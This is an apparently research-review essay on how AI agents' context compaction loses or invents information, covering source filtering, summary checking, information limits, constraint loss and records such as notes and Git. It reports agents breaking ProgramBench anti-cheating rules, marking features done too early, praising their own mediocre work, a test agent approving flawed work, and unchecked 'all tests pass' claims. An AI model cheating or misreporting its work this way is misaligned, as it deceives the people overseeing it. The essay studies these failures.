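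Language models also tend to make claims sound more certain when they rewrite other kinds of text. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tests models on scientific and medical writing and finds that most of them do this. Prompting reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Compaction adds another cause, because most compaction prompts call for decisions or next steps. If the history doesn't contain a next step, the summariser has to work one out.

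### How many entries have no source

Min and Chen also measured how much of the 667 OpenClaw summaries described earlier comes from the summariser and not from the history. The summaries come from 90 AppWorld tasks, each run three times with GPT-5.6 Luna as both the agent and the summariser. An entry counts as supported if a tool output or the previous summary establishes it. To judge this at scale they used Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, and counted entries that scored below 0.5 as unsupported:

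| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4 |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1 |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0 |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7 |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1 |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9 |

A summariser can copy an identifier from a tool output, but a to-do describes work that hasn't happened yet, so there is often no output that could support it. An unsupported to-do therefore isn't necessarily a mistake.

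The percentages are upper bounds, and the true shares may be much lower, because Jev often fails to recognise a source. Min and Chen had language models label 300 decisions and to-dos more carefully and settled the disagreements themselves. Of the 298 entries that also had a usable correctness label, 245 had a source and 53 (18%) did not, which is the only split that fits their published percentages. Jev recognised 64.2% of the entries that had a source, and 96.9% of the entries it scored as supported did have one. These rates imply that it scored about 136 of the 298 (46%) as unsupported, around two and a half times the true number. This ratio can't be used directly to correct the table, because the sample had equal numbers of decisions and to-dos and equal numbers from successful and failed runs. But it suggests that most to-dos could have a source after all.

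The figure for pending user requests mostly reflects how Min and Chen define a source. They don't count the user's prompt as one, because the agent can still read it after compaction. But OpenClaw's scaffold puts the user's task at the top of the pending requests section in every summary. There are 667 summaries, so nearly half of the 1,384 entries are the user's own request, which the summariser didn't invent.

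The previous summary does count as a source, which has the opposite effect. If an unsupported claim such as "Payment timestamps are in UTC" gets into one summary and is repeated in the next, it counts as supported in the second. This may partly explain why the unsupported share of decisions and to-dos fell from 54.9% at the first compaction to 29.6% from the third onwards.

The number of unsupported decisions and to-dos per summary stayed at about four. Only 20.5% of them reappeared in the next summary, so Min and Chen conclude that the summariser writes new ones each time. But their matching method requires almost identical wording, so some of the "new" entries may be old ones rephrased.

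None of these figures measures completeness. A summary of three well-sourced entries would score perfectly even if it left out the skipped integration tests. In the labelled sample, unsupported entries were also correct almost as often as supported ones (90.6% versus 92.2%), where "correct" means that an agent could follow the entry without failing any of the benchmark's checks. An unsupported entry is therefore usually harmless for finishing a task, but the reader of a work report wants to know which statements somebody checked.

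### Acting on an entry without a source

Min and Chen also traced each failed run back to the action that caused the failure. Of the 44 failed runs, they set aside nine from a scenario with a faulty reference solution, which left 35. In 29 of these, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in its summary. Tool outputs supported four of those entries and contradicted three. The other 22 had no support in any tool output.

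| Pattern | Failed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten constraint | 15 | The summary restates the task with a different meaning |
| Invented deliverable | 5 | A to-do calls for reporting a transaction, but the task expects no answer |
| Contradicted state | 3 | The summary lists a payment of $531.00 that doesn't match the records |
| Other | 6 | A partial result appears as complete, or an earlier choice by the agent carries over |
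| Not linked to an entry | 6 | |

In one run with a rewritten constraint, the user wanted to send a friend, Leslie, some movie titles "as per their request". The summary contained the to-do "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message". The agent sent every title in the user's note, including some that Leslie hadn't asked for. The to-do is a reasonable paraphrase except that it omits "as per their request", and without that condition "the movie list" means the whole list.

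In another task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log records each habit as a yes or a no, so the agent should have changed meditation to "no". But the summary recorded a decision to omit meditation, and the agent deleted the line. It made this error in two of three runs. In the third, the summary had the same entry and the agent still succeeded, so a misleading entry makes an error more likely but not certain.

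The tracing shows that agents followed these entries, but not that they would have succeeded without them. On a separate set of 168 AppWorld tasks, the same agent failed 23.2% of its attempts with OpenClaw summaries and 15.9% with its full history. Many of the failures would probably have happened anyway. The same model wrote the summaries and did the tasks, so if it misread an instruction while summarising, it may also have misread it while working.

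The 35 failures also come from only ten scenarios, and one scenario accounts for nine of the 15 rewritten constraints. Min and Chen therefore count each combination of scenario and pattern once, and find that the agent followed an entry in 15 of 19 cases, which is a similar proportion but a small sample. Summaries averaged about four unsupported entries, so successful runs had them too.

### Guesses that turn into answers

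In CompAct-Bench, Chen and colleagues use two labels for errors of this kind. *Premature commitment* means that the summary presents an unresolved hypothesis as settled, with no new evidence. *Factual distortion* means that the summary contradicts the evidence in the history. They compare failed runs in which the agent stopped early, usually with a wrong answer, with those in which it ran out of actions:

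| Error in the summary | Stopped early (%) | Ran out of actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Premature commitment | 56.7 | 46.0 |
| Factual distortion | 40.3 | 35.2 |

The gap in early stops could be due to chance, although it makes sense that an agent would stop sooner if its summary presents a guess as the answer. The percentages fit a group of only 67 failures, about 21 of which came from two search tasks. The link to later behaviour is also modest. Agents acted on an unresolved hypothesis as if it were established in 45.9% of the failures where this was possible. Premature commitment in the summary raised that rate by 5.2 percentage points, and factual distortion raised it by 7.3.

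In one of the two tasks, the agent had to name a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school with a Latin name. Just before the cut, it found Emmanuel College in Warrnambool, Australia. The college fits the merger, but "Emmanuel" is Hebrew, and in the original run the agent kept searching. GLM 5.3 Flash's summary listed the college under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent that continued from it submitted a wrong answer after two of its 31 actions.

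Other summaries recorded the doubt about the name. Agents given these summaries searched for longer, but most still ended up with a wrong school. Only two of the twelve summaries led to the right answer, and in one of those cases the agent reached it by finding a web page that reproduced the benchmark question.

The agent also added an assumption of its own. The question places the school in a town with a history going back to the later 19th century, but in its second round of searches the agent added the words "gold rush town" and kept using them. Chen and colleagues report that every summariser included this as if it were part of the task. Several agents then settled on a college in a gold-rush town, even though that college came from a merger of three schools. The original question was in their context throughout, so keeping the user's wording there doesn't always correct an added assumption.

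Neither label covers an unverified belief that the agent already held and the summariser copied faithfully. The UTC entry would count as premature commitment if the agent had written "probably UTC" in its reasoning. It would get neither label if the agent had dropped the "probably" itself. The published rates therefore leave out assumptions that the agent never marked as assumptions, which are the hardest for a user to discover.

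### Deleting what has no source

Min and Chen's remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, filters the summary before the agent sees it. It works as follows:

1. **Split.** The summariser writes its summary as usual, and the program splits it into entries, one per bullet point.
2. **Retrieve.** For each entry, a keyword search finds the three best-matching passages in the tool outputs and takes up to 2,000 characters of text around each.
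3. **Score.** Jev reads all the entries with these passages, the task, the previous summary and the latest step. For each entry it returns the probability that some of the content came from a tool output or the previous summary, as opposed to being only a plan, a decision or a reading of the task.
4. **Delete.** The program removes every entry that scores below 0.5 and leaves the others word for word. The next compaction starts from this shorter summary.

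The filter deleted 13% to 21% of entries and cost less than $0.002 per task. In the habit-log task, the entry about omitting meditation scored 0.15. Without that entry, the agent went back to the user's instruction and succeeded in all three runs.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs. In the last column, the summarising model, rather than Jev, judged its own entries.

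| Tasks and model | Full history | OpenClaw summary | Filtered by Jev | Filtered by the summariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 | 75.6 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 | 60.0 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 70.5 |

Filtering with Jev increased the number of tasks solved in all four settings. On AppWorld, one model solved 15 more of the 168 tasks and the other solved 12 more. On OfficeBench, a set of 95 tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email, they solved five and two more, respectively, though MiniMax-M3's average success rate there fell by a point.

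The reason the filter works is less clear. In the labelled sample, Jev scored about 136 decisions and to-dos below the threshold. By the same arithmetic as before, only about 48 of them lacked a source, so roughly two-thirds of what the filter would delete from those sections has support. Some of the benefit may come just from having fewer to-dos, which would send the agent back to the original instruction. Min and Chen don't test this by deleting the whole to-do and request sections. They examined ten AppWorld tasks where the filter helped most and traced the original failure to an unsupported entry in four. The choice of entries to delete does matter, though, because the summarising model deleted a similar share and did worse than no filter in three settings.

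The filter can also remove useful information. In one task, it deleted a note in the summary that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered this limit from the user's instruction, but MiniMax-M3 failed in two of three runs.

### What the filter might do to a disclosure

A user who reads a work report most needs to learn about skipped steps and unchecked assumptions, and these are entries that may have no tool output behind them. Min and Chen didn't test such entries, so what follows is an inference from how the filter works. Applied to the payment example, it might have these results:

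| Entry | Evidence in the tool outputs | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Version 4.1 is installed" | The installation log | Kept |
| "Integration tests skipped" | None | Deleted |
| "Integration tests not run: the test-server key is missing" | The output of the command that looked for the key, if the agent ran one | Kept |
| "Assumed that timestamps are in UTC" | None, unless the agent's edited code counts | Uncertain |
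| "Leave the billing folder alone" | None, because it came from the owner | Deleted |

The two entries about the tests record the same omission, but one includes a detail from a tool's output. The filter keeps an entry if any of its content has a source, so an agent's disclosure of a skipped step is more likely to be kept if it includes the concrete reason.

A keyword search is also a poor way to check that something didn't happen, because a skipped step leaves no passage to find. A scaffold could search its full log for a test command instead of judging an entry against three retrieved passages.

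The filter could also make the opposite error and accept the bare claim "Payment timestamps are in UTC". If the agent opened the edited file to check its work, the tool output would contain "UTC", and Jev might accept this as a source even though the agent had written it there based on a guess. To prevent that, a scaffold would have to distinguish the agent's own edits from what it found in the workspace.

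Min and Chen acknowledge the problem with the owner's rule. Each of their benchmark tasks has a single instruction that stays visible, and they note that a longer conversation would require counting earlier user messages as sources. That would be a simple change. There is no similarly easy fix for the loss of skipped steps and assumptions, and that loss wouldn't show up in their results, which measure only whether the agent completed the task.

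### Labelling entries by source

A scaffold could keep the unsupported entries and mark them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' evidence, recommends storing the type of source, the supporting evidence and a level of confidence with each item in an agent's memory. It also recommends separating raw observations from inferences. The payment summary might then read:

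> [tool output] Version 4.1 is installed.
>
> [user] Leave the billing folder alone.
>
> [assumption, unchecked] Payment timestamps are in UTC.
>
> [not done] I didn't run the integration tests because I had no credentials.
>
> [plan] Look for leftover calls to the old interface.

An agent that reads an entry labelled as an assumption can still act on it, and can also report it as an assumption. Min and Chen's scores could provide some of these labels without extra work if the program wrote "no source found" beside a low-scoring entry instead of deleting it. Jev's mistakes would then do less damage, because a supported entry with the wrong label would still be there to read.

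Some indirect evidence suggests that labels affect behaviour. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which agents' memory systems kept claims but lost the limits on how those claims could be used. In that work, storing a label for each memory's authority stopped the resulting unauthorised actions. But the work concerned permissions, and Min and Chen compare their filter only with unfiltered summaries and other compression methods, not with labels.

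Labels also need precise meanings. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a memory system that separates observations from opinions, but its "observations" are profiles that a language model writes from stored facts. In the payment summary, a label like that would hide the distinction the owner needs between observation and guess. Hermes, an open-source agent that Min and Chen cite, uses a cruder safeguard, a notice above each summary telling the agent to treat it as background and not as instructions. This may discourage the agent from carrying out invented to-dos, but it doesn't distinguish the installed version from the guess about UTC.

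### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Slipstream, from a different group also cited here as Chen and colleagues, tests a summary by what the agent goes on to do without it. When the history reaches the threshold, the agent keeps working from its full history while the summariser writes in parallel. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken a few more steps that the summary couldn't have influenced. A judging model then makes two comparisons:

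- whether the summary supports the same plan as those steps
- whether it contains the facts, constraints and results that the agent used in them

If the summary scores at least 7 out of 10, the agent continues from the summary and the extra steps. Otherwise, the system first repairs the gap or error. The plan comparison is meant to catch changes like the one described earlier, where an edit to one file became an edit everywhere. The fact comparison is meant to catch errors like one in a search task, where the agent had identified a performer as Tom Thumb but the summary gave a different name.

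Slipstream raised success rates over ordinary compaction by 2.6 to 8.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on web search, with two fairly small models. In a separate test with one of these models, letting the agent run ahead without the judge did not improve accuracy, so the gain seems to come from the checking. The judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of the coding summaries and 1.0% to 3.5% of the search summaries. Unlike Min and Chen's filter, Slipstream can restore something the summariser left out.

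But it checks a summary against the agent's behaviour, not against the evidence. If the agent already assumes UTC, its next steps will rely on that assumption, and a summary that lists UTC as a fact will match them.

The comparison also covers very few steps, on average 2.1 in search and 3.7 in coding. Chen and colleagues defend this by showing that most errors surface quickly, with 88% of the first visible errors in coding appearing within three steps of the compaction. But that figure counts only errors that changed what the agent did next, and a missing note about skipped tests may change nothing until the agent reports to the owner. If the payment agent spends its next few steps looking for leftover calls, those steps won't show the judge that the summary should have included the note. The judge could catch the omission at a compaction just before the end, when the compared steps might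 include the report, but only if the note had survived every earlier compaction.

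## What happens when summaries are summarised again

On a long task, a note about a skipped test has to get through every compaction between the skipped step and the final report. In the notation introduced earlier, P is the fixed prompt, M the summary and H the history since the last compaction. If C stands for the summariser, then

> Mₜ = C(P, Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ)

At the third compaction, the summariser reads the latest stretch of history in full, the stretch before it as a summary, and the earliest stretch as a summary of a summary. If the first summary leaves out a fact from the earliest stretch, the later summaries can't recover it from the history. Invented entries can also be copied from one summary to the next, although Min and Chen found that most of the unsupported entries in later summaries were newly written.

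Once the chain of summaries loses a fact, the agent can recover it only from outside the chain. In the payment example, the agent can see in the workspace that version 4.1 is installed. But it can relearn that 4.2 breaks login only by breaking login again, and it can relearn the rule about the billing folder only from the owner.

The full transcript usually still exists, so a scaffold could write each summary from it rather than from the previous summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains why Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and other popular agents don't. It estimates that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes. That is a good reason not to do it before every call. Doing it only when the window fills up would be much cheaper, but once the history is longer than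 the window, the model can't read it in one call.

### What a summary of fixed length can hold

Belcak and colleagues' example of an agent that tosses a coin many times leads to a precise limit. Suppose the agent makes *n* fair tosses and the summary is *b* bits long, with *b* smaller than *n*. There are 2ⁿ equally likely sequences of tosses but only 2ᵇ possible summaries. Whoever reads the summary can give one answer for each, and so can be right about at most 2ᵇ sequences:

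> P(recalling all *n* tosses) ≤ 2ᵇ / 2ⁿ = 2ᵇ⁻ⁿ

If a 90-bit summary describes 100 fair coin tosses, the chance of recovering every toss from it is at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A question about a single toss is much easier to answer. If the summary records 90 of the tosses and the reader guesses the other ten, the reader will be right about a randomly chosen toss 95% of the time.

This limit applies to a single compaction as well as to a long series. A summariser that copied its old entries word for word would never lose them, but it would soon run out of room for new ones. As the task goes on, *n* grows and *b* stays roughly the same, so the summary covers a shrinking share of the tosses.

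Real histories hold up better under repeated summarising because they are redundant. An agent reads the same file several times, gets nearly identical error messages from repeated test runs, and makes edits that remain on disk. Belcak and colleagues found that agents could compact after every action and still fix about as many bugs, though their scaffold also supplied the original task each time. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 scored no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.10 below the task average in such runs, although runs that are going badly may also last longer and so need more compactions.

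The owner's rule is more like the result of a coin toss, because a reader couldn't work it out from the rest of the history. But lack of space doesn't explain why the summariser dropped it. "Leave the billing folder alone" is 30 characters long, and a 3,000-token summary has room for about 12,000.

### Limits for other kinds of question

Tirmazi and colleagues extend this reasoning from coin tosses to any set of questions a user might later ask. In their setup, a summariser reads the history and writes a message of limited length. Another model must then answer a user's question from that message alone. Computer scientists already study this arrangement as one-way communication, in which Alice holds some data and sends a single message to Bob, who must answer a question that Alice hasn't seen.

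Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message a sender could give a receiver to keep errors below that rate. The proof is simple because the summariser acts as the sender and the later model as the receiver. Known limits on such messages therefore also apply to compaction.

Suppose an agent notes the *N* outside packages that a codebase uses, and the user later asks whether any of them appear on a list of packages with security flaws. If naming a package takes *m* bits, a summary that always allows a correct answer needs a number of bits proportional to *N* × *m*, so it saves at most a constant factor over copying out the codebase's full package list. The same would apply if the user asked whether the agent had changed any of a list of files, though version control can often answer that question.

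The theory also shows that writing new text can take fewer bits than keeping selected pieces of the old. Suppose any of 1,024 events may have happened, and the summary must let a reader recover exactly which ones did. New text can mark each event yes or no, which takes 1,024 bits. A method that can only keep or delete whole items, at 10 bits each, may need 10,240 bits.

Summarisers don't necessarily achieve what is possible in theory. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and had Anthropic's compaction service shorten it. The prompt explained that the summary would be used only to decide whether a given address had been on the list. They then asked 200 such questions in each of three runs, half of them about addresses that had been on the list:

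| What the model had | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|
| The full list | 2 |
| The service's summary | 50.5, 53.5 and 55.5 in the three runs |
| A Bloom filter of the same size (calculated) | About 32 |
| Lower bound for that size (calculated) | About 26 |

A Bloom filter is a compact data structure for checking whether an item is on a list. The summary did no better than guessing, so its length explains only about half of the errors. The rest come from its content, which mostly described the kinds of address on the list. This result comes from one service and one unusual task, since few users would ask a coding agent to memorise 15,000 addresses.

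The summaries did include a warning that the list was too long to keep and that many answers would be wrong. But they were vague about how much was missing, with estimates of the list's length ranging from "8,000+" to "tens of thousands".

The theory covers only a single compaction, which Tirmazi and colleagues call the most favourable case for the agent. If one compaction can't preserve an answer, a series can't either. How quickly errors build up over a series is still an open problem. OpenAI's Codex warns its users that several compactions can make the model less accurate.

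### Three rounds with twenty constraints

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured the build-up directly. They placed 20 project constraints in a simulated conversation of 88 turns and stated each one once, in passing. Each went against the usual default, such as seven retries instead of three. They then summarised the conversation, added more work and summarised again, for three rounds in all. The table gives averages over five runs:

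| Compactions | Total compression | Kept (%) | Partly kept (%) | Lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 17-fold | 62 | 1 | 37 |
| 3 | 31-fold | 46 | 1 | 53 |

The second round kept only 68% of the constraints left by the first, and the third kept 74% of those left by the second. If each round had kept 91%, about 75% of the original constraints would have survived all three.

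One possible reason is that the first summary could save space by dropping small talk and repetition, leaving later summaries little to cut except content. But the total compression increased with every round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of summarising repeatedly from the effect of summarising more tightly. A fairer comparison would also compress the original conversation 31-fold in a single step.

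Zahn and Chana's other tests suggest that the results depend heavily on the set-up. Claude could answer 40% of questions about 2,000 invented drug measurements after a single 37-fold compression. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered none after a single fivefold compression.

According to Zahn and Chana, the model went back to the defaults without expressing doubt about the constraints it had lost. That makes the loss hard to spot in a work report. An agent that sets three retries because three is normal has no reason to mention it, and the user may not think to ask.

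They propose storing each fact in a database outside the context window, under a subject and a property. Compaction can't change these entries, and the store scored 100% on the same constraints. But it returns a fact only when queried. An agent that no longer knows there is a rule about retries may never look it up, whereas a pinned rule is always in its context.

### Thirty compactions on ProgramBench

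Salle and colleagues studied a longer series of compactions in real agent runs on ProgramBench. The task's three anti-cheating rules appear only in the first message, which the scaffold doesn't keep. After each compaction, Claude Sonnet 5 judged how many of the three were missing from the summary. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing these verdicts and mostly agreed with them. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the judge had counted a rule as kept when the researcher hadn't, so the true losses may be slightly higher than the judge's counts.

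On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, a loss of about 31%. If every later compaction lost the same share of the remaining rules, the number missing after *t* compactions would be

> missing = 3 × (1 − 0.693ᵗ)

The observed losses are much smaller than this predicts:

| Compaction | Rules missing (observed) | Rules missing (constant 31% loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 0.92 |
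| 10th | 1.93 | 2.92 |
| 15th | 2.41 | 2.99 |
| 30th | 2.65 | 3.00 |

Between the first and tenth compactions, the summaries lost an average of only about 7% of the remaining rules each time. A rule may become safer once it is in the summary, because the next summariser can copy it from there. But differences between the models could produce the same pattern. The percentages given earlier for these rules amount to 2.73 missing rules per summary for GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

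To see how such differences affect an average, suppose half of the runs lose 60% of their remaining rules at every compaction and the other half lose 2%. The average loss at the first compaction is again 31%. By the tenth, the first group has lost practically everything and the second has lost about half a rule, so an average of 1.77 rules are missing, not far from the observed 1.93. This holds for any mixture of rates. If *s* is the share of rules that a run keeps at each compaction, then

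> average of *s*ᵗ ≥ (average of *s*)ᵗ

so a single average rate overstates the later losses whenever the runs differ. The same caution applies to losses in real coding sessions. About 64% of process instructions in SWE-chat survived one compaction, and a constant rate would leave 17% after four. The true figure could be much higher if some sessions produce consistently careful summaries.

By the thirtieth compaction, however, this invented mixture predicts 2.18 missing rules, well below the observed 2.65. A likely reason is that the later points come from different runs than the earlier ones. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted roughly three to six times as often as Claude Opus 4.6, averaged across the benchmarks. Few Opus runs can have reached a thirtieth compaction, so the later points probably come mostly from the GPT models. The last value is also close to GPT-5.3-Codex's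 overall average.

When Salle and colleagues split the results by model, the GPT models' summaries already lacked more than one rule on average after the first compaction. Part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 therefore comes from a change in which models are averaged, and the combined curve overstates how much each further compaction adds. The end of the curve is also unreliable because very few runs went past the 28th compaction.

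### Whether the lost rules started the cheating

In their main text, Salle and colleagues state that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain how it started. Their appendix supports this for only one of the three models. It counts the runs that broke a rule by when they first did so:

| When the run first broke a rule | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
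|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first compaction | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Later, with the rule in the latest summary | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Later, with the rule missing from it | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 usually broke a rule within about the first 30 of some 1,400 steps, while the original instructions were still in its context, so compaction can't have caused those violations. The GPT models mostly broke a rule later, after a summary that no longer contained it.

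Leaving out the unclear cases, 16 of the 19 runs (84%) that first broke a rule after a compaction did so when the latest summary lacked that rule. That is roughly what chance would produce, because all the violations after a first compaction broke the ban on using the internet, and 79% of the summaries in runs that hadn't cheated before their first compaction lacked that ban. The lost rule may have contributed to some of these violations, but the timing isn't good evidence that it did.

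Salle and colleagues also rescored the ProgramBench and PostTrainBench runs, giving zero to any that broke a rule. Under the original scoring, the average score stayed within 0.07 of the task average however often the agent compacted. Under the new scoring, the average score fell from 0.03 below the task average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more compactions. Runs with more compactions are also longer, so the agent has more time to break a rule whether or not compaction contributes. Each group contains at most three violations per model.

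## Restarting from notes, version control and saved transcripts

A note in a file on disk stays the same until somebody edits it, however many times the agent's context is compacted. An agent in a fresh window can read the note as easily as one that has been working for hours. What the agent knows after a restart depends on what it or the scaffold saved, and on whether the agent reads it.

### Anthropic's start-up routine

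Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a scaffold that has Claude build a large web application, such as a clone of claude.ai, over many sessions. Each session begins in a fresh window. The software could also compact, but Anthropic found that compaction wasn't enough, partly because the summary didn't always give the agent clear instructions for continuing. The scaffold addresses four failures:

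| Failure | What the first session prepares | What later sessions do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees some progress and declares the whole project finished | A list of every feature the project needs | Read the list and pick one unfinished feature |
| The agent leaves bugs or undocumented work behind, often because it ran out of context halfway through a feature | A code repository and a progress file | Read both, test the app, and save the work and a progress note before ending |
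| The agent marks a feature as finished too early | The same list | Test the feature carefully before changing its mark |
| The agent spends time working out how to run the app | A start-up script | Read and run the script |

The first session differs from the later ones only in its prompt. For the claude.ai clone, the model used that session to expand the user's request into more than 200 features, each marked as failing. The entry for the "New Chat" button lists five test steps, ending with a check that the new conversation appears in the sidebar. In later sessions, the model may change only the mark that shows whether a feature works. Anthropic stores the list as JSON because the model was less likely to make improper changes to it than to ordinary text. But JSON doesn't prevent such changes, so the protection depends on the model following its instructions.

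A later session starts like this:

1. The agent prints the name of its working directory, the only place where it may edit files.
2. It reads the progress file and the recent entries in the version history.
3. It reads the feature list and picks the most important unfinished feature.
4. It starts the app and tests that the basic functions still work.

The agent writes new code only after these steps. The test in step 4 is valuable because it doesn't rely on anything an earlier session wrote. If the progress file describes a working app but the app is broken, the agent finds out before adding more code.

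The feature list also keeps an omission visible when nobody mentions it, because an unbuilt feature stays marked as failing until an agent changes the mark. In the earlier subtraction, omissions = R − D, the required steps R are now in a file that no summariser rewrites. If the payment agent had started with a list that included the integration tests, the missing tests would still have been on it at the end.

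Rules about how to work fit this format less well. A feature starts as failing and passes once somebody builds it, but a rule such as "The billing folder is unchanged" would start as passing and could fail at any step. An agent that works through the unfinished entries would therefore never select it.

The marks are also only as reliable as the agent's testing. Without specific instructions, Claude often changed some code, ran small tests and didn't notice that the feature didn't work for a user. It did much better when Anthropic gave it a browser and told it to test as a person would. It still couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that used them tended to have more bugs. The post is a report of engineering experience, and Anthropic gives no success rates with and without these measures, so we can't tell from it how much each one contributes.

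In a follow-up post, Anthropic moved the testing to a separate agent because agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. Before each block of work, the building agent and the testing agent agreed in a file on what "done" would mean. The agreement for one block, a level editor for a game, had 27 criteria. A pass mark from this system is better evidence for a later report because it comes from an agent that didn't write the code. But the testing agent needed several rounds of adjustment. In early runs it found real problems, then talked itself into approving the work. The full system cost over 20 times as much as a single agent when Anthropic compared them on a game-making app.

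### Memory tools and other notes

A progress file is set up for one scaffold and its agent, but any developer can use a memory tool for the same purpose. Anthropic's documentation page *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that Claude can view, create, edit, rename and delete. The developer's program stores the files, so they outlast the context window.

When a developer switches the tool on, Anthropic's service adds instructions to the system prompt for the model to view the directory before doing anything else and to record its progress as it works. They include the warning "ASSUME INTERRUPTION: Your context window might be reset at any moment". Because the warning applies from the first step, the agent has a reason to write things down while the details are still in its window. If the warning came only just before compaction, the scaffold might already have cleared the tool outputs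 that the notes should describe.

The instruction to read the directory first matters just as much, because it makes the agent read its notes at every start, even when it doesn't suspect that it has forgotten something.

Anthropic recommends combining the tool with compaction and using the notes for whatever must survive the summary. For software projects, it suggests a feature checklist and a progress log of finished and remaining work. Most compaction prompts specify the same kinds of content. The suggested log has no place for failed attempts, skipped steps or assumptions, so a developer who wants these recorded has to ask for them.

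Notes aren't permanent either. The model can delete a line or a whole file, and its command for creating a file may overwrite an existing one. Anthropic advises developers to periodically delete files that nobody has opened for a long time. This keeps the directory small, but it could remove a warning that version 4.2 broke login before somebody considers upgrading again months later.

These documents contain little evidence about how much notes help. Anthropic reports that, on an internal test of search tasks, clearing old tool results improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and clearing combined with the memory tool improved it by 39%. If both are relative gains, the memory tool added about 8% to what clearing achieved alone (1.39 / 1.29 = 1.08). These figures come from the company that sells the tool, and they measure success at searching, not whether the notes were complete.

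Standing rules can also go in a file. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, reads files named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. These files are meant for facts that every session needs, such as build commands and "always do X" rules. The owner's rule about the billing folder applies to one upgrade, so it isn't an obvious candidate, but a temporary line in CLAUDE.md would reach every new session, unlike a chat message.

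People can also read and correct notes. A developer writing on slhck.info (2026) used Claude Code's built-in compaction heavily at first, but switched to written handoffs because it was hard to see what compaction had kept or discarded.

### What version control records

The version history that the agent reads at start-up comes from Git, a program that stores successive versions of a project's files. Programmers call the stored project a repository and each saved version a commit. A commit contains the state of the files that Git tracks, a link to the previous commit, the author's name, the date and a message in which the author describes the change. Comparing two versions gives a diff, which shows the lines that differ. If the shop used version 3.9 of the payment library before the upgrade, the diff might include these lines:

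> − payment-library 3.9
>
> + payment-library 4.1

The minus sign marks a removed line and the plus sign an added one. The diff is a reliable record of the result because Git computes it from the files, so it doesn't depend on the agent remembering all six edits or describing them correctly.

But a diff depends only on its two end points. The payment agent went from 3.9 to 4.2 and back to 4.1, and

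> diff(3.9 → 4.2 → 4.1) = diff(3.9 → 4.1)

If the agent commits only at the end, nothing in the repository shows that it ever tried 4.2. If it commits the attempt and then reverts it, the history contains both commits. Anthropic's scaffold encourages the agent to use Git to go back to working code, but the agent can also do that by discarding uncommitted edits, which leaves no record of them in the repository.

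An agent can miss an earlier attempt even if it was committed. It might try 4.2 on a branch, a separate line of commits, and delete the branch when the login breaks. The *git cookbook*, a university guide, warns that deleting a branch before merging it leaves commits that are "lost" without a name. The agent won't see them in the ordinary version history in its next session.

Git doesn't record the commands an agent ran, so it can't show whether any tests ran unless they left a tracked file. It also doesn't record actions outside the repository, such as sending an email, changing a live database or issuing a refund. Developers usually configure Git to ignore some files, often including those with passwords and local settings, so it doesn't record changes to these either.

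The reasons for a change appear only in the commit message or in code comments, and both are the agent's own claims. If the payment agent writes "Upgrade to 4.1, all tests pass", Git stores the message whether or not any tests ran. The owner can use the diff to check the upgrade but not the test results. The next session reads the message during start-up and has no reason to doubt it unless its own tests fail. An unsupported claim can therefore reach a fresh window through the version history without passing through the summariser.

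### The payment example in four records

The table below compares the four records for the payment example, assuming that the notes follow Anthropic's pattern of listing finished and remaining work, that the agent made a single commit at the end, and that the scaffold stored the whole transcript.

| Item | Summary | Notes | Version control | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Goal: upgrade to version 4 | Yes | Yes | Only in the commit message | Yes |
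| (b) Rule: leave the billing folder alone | No | Only if the agent wrote it down | No, just an unchanged folder | Yes, in the owner's words |
| (c) Finished work: six edited files | Yes, in outline | Yes, in outline | Yes, line by line | Yes |
| (d) Failed attempt: 4.2 broke login | No | Only if the agent wrote it down | No | Yes, with the command and the error |
| (e) Skipped step: no integration tests | No | As unfinished, if the feature list includes the tests | No | Only as the absence of a test command, unless the agent mentioned it |
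| (f) Assumption: timestamps are in UTC | No | Only if the agent wrote it down | The code, but not that it rests on a guess | Perhaps, in the agent's reasoning |

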